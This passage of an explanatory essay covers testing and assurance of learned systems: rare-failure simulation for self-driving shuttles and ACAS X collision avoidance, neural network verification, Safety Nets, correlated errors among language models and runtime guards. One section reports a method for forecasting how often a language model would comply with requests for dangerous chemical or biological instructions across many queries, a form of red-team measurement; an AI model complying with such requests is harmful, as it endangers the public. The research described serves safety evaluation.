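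Long encounters are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step. If each ratio can range from ½ to 2, the weights after 50 steps can differ by a factor of 10³⁰, so a few runs may dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer found that existing methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions, and proposed one that adapts the sampling to the situation at each step (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

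### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers may want to find a failure they can fix more than they want to estimate a failure rate. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, separates the goals of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure is often too easy to be useful. For example, a simulated pedestrian can jump out so close to the car that no braking system could prevent a collision.

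Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent that controls whatever is random in the simulator, such as a pedestrian's steps. At each step, the opponent receives the logarithm of the probability of its move, so less likely moves lower its score more. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, or loses points according to how far the system was from failing. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most probable path to failure has the highest score.

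Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the FAA was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their targeted search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft found a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the one told to climb started from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system told all three to climb at the same rate, because it coordinated aircraft only in pairs.

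The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the search pushed them towards collision. Lee and colleagues cite a rate from separate simulations of nearly six million encounters, in which a later prototype had 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 2.2 for the older system it was to replace. The other 82 searches may have found no collision because none was possible from those starting positions or because the search missed it, so they do not show that those encounters were safe.

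The search can also fail because of how it is rewarded. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an opponent rewarded for likely moves may learn to make only those moves and never reach a failure. The usual remedy is to reward it for getting closer to a failure, for example by reducing the distance between car and pedestrian, but some failures have no obvious measure of closeness. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance. It found collisions with a crossing pedestrian that other learning methods had missed.

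*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a second search method to commercial driving planners, which fail far less often than the simple driver models common in research. Both methods found failures, and the patterns extracted from those failures caused collisions again in similar scenarios. But the searches tended to overfit to particular scenarios and to settle on one kind of failure, so they could miss other kinds.

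### Virtual traffic around a real car

In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published an attempt in *Nature* to apply accelerated testing to a physical vehicle. They removed the long stretches of normal driving from traffic data and used the dangerous moments to train virtual drivers. A real automated car then drove on an urban and a highway test track in Michigan while its software responded to this virtual traffic. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method can reduce the testing miles required by 99.99 percent. That reduction would shrink the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation to 27,500.

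The virtual traffic in these tests misbehaves far more often than real traffic, so testers have to weight the crashes, as in importance sampling, to estimate a real-world crash rate. The method reduces the testing needed only for dangers that come from other drivers, because the virtual traffic creates only those dangers. A virtual car also doesn't appear in a real camera's image unless software adds it, so testers learn more about how a vehicle reacts than about what it can detect.

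### Simulators learned from recordings

Programmers used to build driving simulators by hand. Many newer ones are world models, which learn from recordings to predict how a scene will continue after a given action. *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives the shortage of recorded edge cases as a main reason for using them. One such model, GAIA-2, was trained on about 25 million video sequences from three countries. It can generate views from several cameras and lets the operator control individual road users.

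Driving logs can bias the world models trained on them, because almost every dangerous moment in a log ends without a crash after somebody brakes or swerves. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) warns that a model trained on such logs learns what follows a dangerous situation only from the cases that ended well. If the model cannot generate a collision, a reckless path looks as safe as a cautious one. The study proposes a "neutral" world model that aims to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either. It also tested whether driving decisions guided by the model carried over to a real van in staged encounters with crossing pedestrians.

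Each generated scene also needs checking. *WM-Cov* (2026) finds that open-ended generation can expose rare events but also produces duplicates, impossible motion and roads that contradict the map. It therefore counts a simulated drive as evidence only after an audit has compared the scene testers requested with the one they got, and established what the generated scene adds to those already covered. Because a world model reacts to the vehicle under test, a failure found with one version of the shuttle's software may not recur with the next.

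### What no run can contain

A simulator contains only what somebody modelled or what was in its training data. More runs reduce the statistical error, but they cannot add objects that the simulator lacks, such as an umbrella.

Random recombination does still produce surprises. No one scripted the encounter in which three aircraft all climbed together. It resulted from rules that each looked sensible, although the ACAS X developers said they already knew of the problem. Many accidents are new combinations of familiar things, and computers can try combinations much faster than people can list them.

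Whether a simulator can produce a failure nobody thought of depends on the rules for its virtual people. In the example of the crossing attendant who steps back to the kerb for a second group of children, the simulator could well produce the collision if virtual children follow the attendant regardless of traffic, but not if virtual pedestrians cross only when the road is clear. In the umbrella example, the difficulty is making the image realistic enough, because a detector may handle a rendered umbrella well but a real one that is wet and reflective badly.

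Checking a simulator's estimate of a rare collision rate against the road requires measuring that rate on the road, which takes the millions of hours that simulation was meant to save. Developers can measure the gap between simulation and the road only for things they can observe often, such as braking distance or the share of staged pedestrians that the detector misses. A large gap on these measures would discredit the simulator, but its rare events would remain unchecked even if the gap were small. Known distortions also bias the results in both directions. Survivorship bias makes a learned simulator too optimistic, while the ACAS X simulator made some collisions look more likely than they are because it left out the early warnings that real pilots get about nearby traffic.

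A failure found in simulation is more useful than a failure rate calculated from simulation, because engineers can stage the failure with a real shuttle and a dummy to see whether it happens. They can't check a rate of 10⁻⁷ this way.

### Forecasting from near misses

Testing language models avoids part of this problem, because testers can give them the same kind of text that users will. But a test may use a thousand queries while a popular model receives billions, so testing can miss rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying, and this probability measures how close the query came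 to eliciting the behaviour.

The method converts each query's P into a score, −ln(−ln P), and keeps the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the top scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending a line fitted to these scores gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. On this line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln P by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has P = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has P = 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, so the worst in 10,000 should have P = 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400.

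Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low make a system look safer than it is.

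This is still much more informative than a pass-or-fail test, in which a thousand refusals support only an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion requires six. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they do not cover new uses of the model or people who adapt their requests to its answers.

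### Right once and right every time

On ordinary tasks too, a model with a good average score can be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each variant.

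| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try figure raised to the 16th power. The models do better than that because each one keeps getting the same questions wrong. Trying again therefore helps less than the averages imply. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so a second company's model would often have been a poor check on the first.

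Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. About one failure in six involved a partly hidden object, which is also the shuttle's problem with umbrellas. Letting a model reason for longer helped little with vision. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the share of families passed by 3 percentage points in vision tasks, compared with 42 points in mathematical and symbolic tasks.

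Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong. As in importance sampling, hard cases therefore appear more often than they would in ordinary use, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. Converting them would require weights based on how often users ask such questions, which nobody has measured.

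## Proof over every input: aircraft collision avoidance

Some learned components have so few possible inputs that engineers can check every one. The best-studied example comes from ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems whose prototype once instructed three simulated aircraft to climb at the same time.

### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, avoids collisions by turning. Every second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or weak right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or strong right turn (3 degrees a second). The advisory depends on the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

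Designers work out the best choices in advance. They divide each quantity into steps, which gives a grid of possible encounters, and calculate a score Q(s, a) for every advisory a in every state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, with a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for alerts. T is the probability that the encounter will be in state s′ a second later. The maximum is over the next advisory a′, and γ is a discount factor. A computer starts with every score at zero and repeats the calculation until the scores converge. In flight, the software finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the highest score there.

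The resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores change smoothly shrinks the table by a factor of 180, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). That still leaves 120 million points with five scores each, or over 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics would need the scores to fit in less than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

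Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's at 2 percent of the grid points. To make it faster, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, there were 1.47 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters with the table and 1.85 with the first set of small networks. After changes to the training, the networks' rate was 1.45, about the same as the table's. But the simulations covered only a sample of the possible encounters.

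### Ten properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of these 45 networks. Each has 300 internal nodes, and each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we knew which nodes had positive sums, the network would reduce to a linear calculation, which standard methods handle easily. But with 300 nodes, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of positive and non-positive sums.

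Reluplex avoids trying every combination of cases. It starts from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and temporarily lets nodes break the positive-or-zero rule. It then repairs them one at a time, and considers a node's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the nodes in this way, the constraints determined which case applied to each of the others.

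To prove a property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, so Reluplex looks for an input in that range that produces a different advisory. If none exists, the property holds throughout the range, including between grid points.

Six of the ten properties held on every network tested, although Katz and colleagues tested four of these six on only one network each. Another property held on 41 networks, but the search ran out of time on the other four. One failed on 35 of 36 networks, in a way that Katz and colleagues later judged acceptable. One remained undecided. For property 8, Reluplex found a real mistake, an input on which the network disagreed with the table.

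Even though these networks are small, proving one property of one of them took 50 hours. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex rounds its arithmetic to save time, so its proofs are not completely rigorous.

### Following an encounter through time

A series of sensible advisories can still end in a collision, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call the ten properties "sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They built two simplified public systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs or descents, and tried to prove that the aircraft would stay apart.

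Their method, reachability analysis, divides the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. The analysis then works out where the aircraft could be a second later under each advisory and marks every cell they could enter. It repeats this until a near collision becomes reachable or the set of marked cells stops changing. A "safe" result is a proof because the marked cells cover every state the aircraft could reach. They also include some states the aircraft could not reach, so an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

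Both systems passed under narrow assumptions. The climbing system was safe if the intruder flew level and the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. The turning system was safe if the intruder flew straight and the protected aircraft turned at exactly the advised rate. Julian and Kochenderfer could allow small deviations, of 0.2 degrees a second, only after retraining the networks to alert more often. They could not prove safety when the two aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position measurements could be wrong by 5 percent.

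Verifying the turning system took 14.8 billion queries to the verification tool and 227 hours of processor time, with both speeds fixed. Allowing ten values for each speed would multiply the number of cells by 100. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no proof existed that the full set of 45 networks prevents near collisions, and set out to provide one.

### Storing every disagreement

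A Safety Net takes a more direct approach. Engineers train a network on every grid point in the table, then compare its advisory at each point with the table's. Wherever the two differ, they save the table's advisory in a separate store. In flight, the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and checks the store for that point. If it finds an entry, it uses the saved advisory, and otherwise it runs the network. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, although a worse network needs a larger store.

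This deals with a weakness that average accuracy can hide. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states that needed no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those that did. (Part of the gap may come from changes to the tables since the networks were trained, because these tables have about 450 million points and the earlier one had 120 million.)

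At the German Aerospace Center, Johann Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for the two simplified systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports these results:

| | Turning system | Climbing system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 nodes | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 nodes |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
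| Disagreements to store | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The study reports reductions of about 860 and 18 times by comparing these totals with the 4 GiB or more that full ACAS X tables need. But the full tables cover far more encounters than the simplified ones, which Julian and Kochenderfer put at 40.6 megabytes and 1.22 gigabytes. Compared with the simplified tables, the reductions are closer to 8.5 and 5.5 times.

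These savings come mostly from keeping only the best advisory and discarding the scores. A plain list with one byte per grid point would take about 36.5 megabytes for the climbing system and 2.2 for the other, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact store would reduce the climbing system to about 20 MiB, smaller than its plain list.

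Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without a neural network by turning each one into a binary decision diagram, which is a decision tree with its identical branches merged. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory. Like the Safety Nets, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS X needs when several intruders are nearby. But the single-intruder result suggests that engineers may not need a learned component in cases where they can check one completely.

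### What the guarantee covers

The Safety Nets' guarantee applies only at the grid points. In the turning system, bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At 20,000 feet away, that moves the intruder nearly 1,600 feet to one side, whereas a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet. An advisory can therefore match the table exactly and still be meant for a noticeably different encounter. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a 2021 version that used formal verification to cover the continuous regions between grid points, but only for two fixed speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

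The new turning system also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second). Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-range table would need about 1.2 billion points, compared with the 53,792 that each of their turning networks covers. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove that the aircraft would stay apart when their speeds are equal, and matching the table does not prove it either.

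The Safety Nets also depend on their inputs being correct. Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft broadcasts its position. If a broadcast is wrong, the system will issue the correct advisory for the reported positions, which may be the wrong advisory for the actual ones.

Finally, the table may be wrong. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties against the ACAS Xu tables, four failed for at least one previous advisory, two of them only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had never tested. It isn't clear whether the tables or the properties should change. The network is also not always mistaken when it disagrees with a table. In one simulated encounter, Julian and colleagues' network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision that would have occurred under the table's advisories. A Safety Net would have replaced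 the network's advisory with the table's.

### From tables to cameras

A Safety Net works because the table specifies the required output for every input, and there are few enough inputs to check them all. Zietsman quotes an objection from a report on neural networks in aviation, that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Checking every grid point makes that link deterministic. It also satisfies EASA's request for generalisation bounds, because there are no unseen inputs within the grid.

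The shuttle's pedestrian detector has no such specification, and more powerful verification tools would not supply one. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which often process images, but a verifier still needs a property to prove. The usual choice is robustness, meaning that a small change to an image does not change the result, but a perfectly robust detector could still miss every person behind an umbrella. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that methods that guarantee robustness have not scaled to a car's object detector, and that the actual goal is accurate perception.

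People can specify some parts of perception. Bloomfield and Rushby mention work that verifies lane detection, but note that software without machine learning can also detect lanes. The decision diagrams raised the same doubt about whether ACAS Xu needs machine learning. A good specification makes a learned component easier to verify, but often also makes it less necessary.

Proof is more useful for what the shuttle does after perception. Engineers can specify when the shuttle must brake, given a list of nearby people with their positions and speeds. They could analyse a learned planner much as Julian and Kochenderfer analysed their networks, but the result would hold only if the list were correct.

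### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to far more capable AI. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within the model. Reachability analysis for aircraft is a small working example. Its world model is a set of limits on how aircraft move, its specification is that two aircraft never come too close to each other, and its verifier checks every cell.

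The example supports the proponents on one important point, that trying to prove safety forces engineers to state their assumptions and can expose a real problem when the proof fails. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed pilots of the climbing system three seconds to react, the analysis found paths to a near collision. A pilot still following the previous advisory could pass through the intruder's altitude, causing the network to reverse its advice, and this could happen repeatedly. After they added a rule against repeated reversals, the proof succeeded. The proposal also allows the world model to include uncertainty, so a proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm without ruling harm out.

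Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, and that seems right for a public street. The aircraft proofs depended on tight limits on how everyone moves. A pedestrian at the kerb could step out at any moment, so a shuttle that had to avoid every physically possible collision could hardly pass anyone except very slowly. It could go faster if the proof took into account how likely people are to step out, but that probability would have to come from outside the proof.

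AI systems have recently become very good at writing proofs that a simple program can check, so no one has to trust the AI that wrote them. This removes much of the work of proof. It should help most with ordinary software, such as the control program of an emergency brake, where engineers can write the specification but a full proof has often taken too much effort. It may also lead to better methods for verifying networks, and AI could help draft the world models and specifications.

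But a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from a definition. If an AI system wrote a formal definition of "pedestrian" that left out people hidden behind umbrellas, even a flawless proof about the detector would not cover them. Finding the omission would take people who know the street, or tests conducted there. The main obstacle for camera perception was the missing specification, and faster proof does not remove that obstacle.

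The shuttle's makers could instead require it to stop for any solid object within its braking distance. This requirement is easier to write down because nobody has to define a person. Engineers could then prove that the brake responds correctly to every distance reading, but they would have to measure whether the sensor gives a correct reading for a person in a wet coat behind an umbrella.

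## Experiments on redundancy and runtime guards

A separate obstacle brake can stop the shuttle for someone its pedestrian detector has missed. Suppose the detector and the brake each miss one person in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. About 30,000 staged encounters without a miss would support a limit of 10⁻⁴ for each device, whereas supporting 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million. Redundancy therefore seems to justify a very strong claim with far less testing.

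The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the joint probability could be anywhere from zero (if each device catches everyone the other misses) to 10⁻⁴ (if both miss the same people). Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out, provided the components have separate housings, power supplies and shielding, but not for design mistakes, which come from human reasoning.

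### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, the programs run side by side, and a voter adopts the majority's output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. (Leveson is the engineer who later designed STPA.)

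Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million.

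Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If failures were independent, there would have been only about 126 such cases, given the programs' individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

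*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems from several companies. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures by a factor of three, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups never failed. If failures had been independent, voting would have reduced them by a factor of more than a thousand.

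Both experiments used small programs for a single task, so their figures may not apply elsewhere. Butler and Finelli add that an experiment can show that failures are dependent, but not that they are independent at the low failure rates required for aircraft. In their example, each version fails once every 10⁵ hours and two fail together once every 10⁷ hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would estimate the joint rate at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low.

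### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail in situation x. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail in that situation with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the situations that occur in use gives

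P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Independence predicts the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It is never negative, so pairs chosen this way do no better on average than independence predicts, and they match that prediction only if every situation is equally difficult.

Suppose 99 percent of situations are easy, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, and 1 percent are hard, with a failure probability of 10⁻². A single program then fails with probability

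0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

which is close to the one in 10,000 assumed for the shuttle. Independence would put the joint failure probability at the square of this, 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The actual figure is

0.99 × (10⁻⁵)² + 0.01 × (10⁻²)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about 80 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the hard 1 percent.

The same reasoning applies to neural networks if θ(x) is the share of possible training runs that produce a network failing on x. If a person behind an umbrella is hard for any camera system to recognise, a second network trained on similar pictures will often miss the same person. Testing the two networks separately would not reveal this overlap, because each would still have its one-in-10,000 failure rate.

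Engineers can do better by making the two devices differ on purpose. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that, with this forced diversity, joint failures can in theory be rarer than under independence. Each device has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. This covariance is negative if the situations that are hard for one device tend to be easy for the other.

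For example, suppose low sun is hard for the shuttle's camera and heavy rain is hard for its range sensor. Each condition occurs 1 percent of the time, and the two never occur together. If each sensor fails with probability 10⁻² in its hard condition and 10⁻⁵ otherwise, the probability that both fail is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, roughly a sixth of what it would be if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to base the obstacle brake on a different kind of sensor instead of a second camera network. If heavy rain impairs both sensors, most of the advantage disappears.

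Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software may freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Poor calibration can shift the position of everything a sensor reports, while the sensor appears to be working normally. In both cases, the backup could receive bad data.

### Models from different companies

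In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often separately trained language models make the same mistakes, using 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, better models will be less useful as checks on each other than their accuracy suggests.

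A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly, while a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can badly understate how often all the models fail at once. On open-ended tasks, these estimates were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

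Models' errors are also correlated on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

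Voting helps more when the models write programs, but still much less than it would if their failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. That proportion was below 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models helped far more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

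Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps relate such results to safety. If two models have error probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

One experiment tested 15 language models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered their correlation, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. At error rates this high, accuracy matters about as much as correlation.

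Correlation matters much more at the low error rates that safety requires. If two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the probability that both miss the same person is 10⁻⁶. With ρ = 0.26, it is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The second detector would then catch about three quarters of the people the first one misses, instead of 99.9 percent. The correlation between two pedestrian detectors could be quite different from one measured on written statements, so the shuttle's makers would have to measure it themselves. They would need many examples of people the first detector missed, which are rare if the detector is good.

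### A guard simple enough to check

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by making the second device a runtime guard that only enforces a safety limit. The learned system performs the task, and the guard takes control if the system is about to break the limit. Because the guard does so little, engineers can specify it fully and check it by ordinary methods.

Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is a drone flown by AI that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted block of airspace, called a geofence. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back if it gets too close to the boundary. The guard has to act early enough for the drone to turn in time, so a drone that needs 50 metres to turn at full speed must start turning at least 50 metres before the boundary.

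The guard works even in situations nobody foresaw, because it needs only the drone's position. It doesn't matter whether the AI heads for the boundary because of a strange cloud, a bad software update or a gap in its training. Bloomfield and Rushby present the drone as a design that engineers could assure, not as a flight test. The guarantee depends on the navigation system and on the permitted airspace being free of anything the drone could hit.

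A guard this simple also makes the redundancy calculation easier to justify. Suppose the AI would fly the drone out of the permitted airspace on one flight in 10,000, and the engineers are 99 percent sure that the guard has no faults. Even if a faulty guard would fail on all of those flights, the chance that the drone leaves the airspace on a given flight is at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. This calculation requires only that the engineers' confidence in the guard be unrelated to how often the AI would leave the airspace, not that the two systems fail independently.

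### When the guard also has to see

A geofence does not help the shuttle much, because the shuttle's safety depends on where other people are. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate guards that need machine learning to perceive their surroundings from guards that can work without it. They think engineers can give strong assurance only for guards that work without it.

In one common design, a guard checks each planned movement against the shuttle's own map of nearby objects. Engineers can write and verify the guard's rules, such as keeping a certain distance from people. But if the detector misses someone behind an umbrella, that person is not on the map, and the guard will approve a movement that hits them.

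An obstacle brake with its own range sensor avoids this problem, but it must either brake late or brake for some harmless objects, and braking is not always the right response. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic brakes on current cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against cars crossing at junctions. Speed also matters. A shuttle travelling at 5 metres a second and braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, stops in 5 metres. A car on a motorway at 30 metres a second needs 75 metres even if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. At that distance, it is much harder to tell a stopped vehicle from an overhead sign without learned perception.

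Their solution is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's normal control system runs the plant efficiently, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly checked system shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the main AI might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A second AI system, with its own perception, would treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so the emergency brake would rarely have to act. The safety claim depends on the brake, and the second AI system only has to make emergency braking tolerably rare.

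### Guard the part or trust it?

This approach places as little trust as possible in learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby call it the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance for the learned component itself.

The main argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that a simple guard cannot recognise everything that matters. A good perception system could recognise that a child is about to run into the road, allowing the car to slow down several seconds before an obstacle brake could detect anything. A guard also adds complexity and can create new hazards, for example by braking suddenly in front of a bus. As perception improves, the learned component will prevent more of the accidents, so neglecting it to perfect the guard would be a mistake.

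Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this and welcome better learned components, but they do not count such improvements as assurance. This seems right. The shuttle's makers should use the best detector they can get, but if its error rate is one in 1,000, their safety case should not depend on a rate of one in a billion.

How much of the safety claim the guard can support depends on the machine. It can support nearly all of the claim for the drone, and perhaps most of it for a shuttle at walking pace. For a car on a motorway, the claim depends much more on learned perception and is correspondingly weaker.

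### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of guard monitors the inputs and raises an alarm when a scene seems unlike the training data. It usually measures how far a new image is from the nearest training image, or how improbable the image is under a model of the training data. Raw pixels are not much use for this, so the guard uses features that a neural network has learned to extract.

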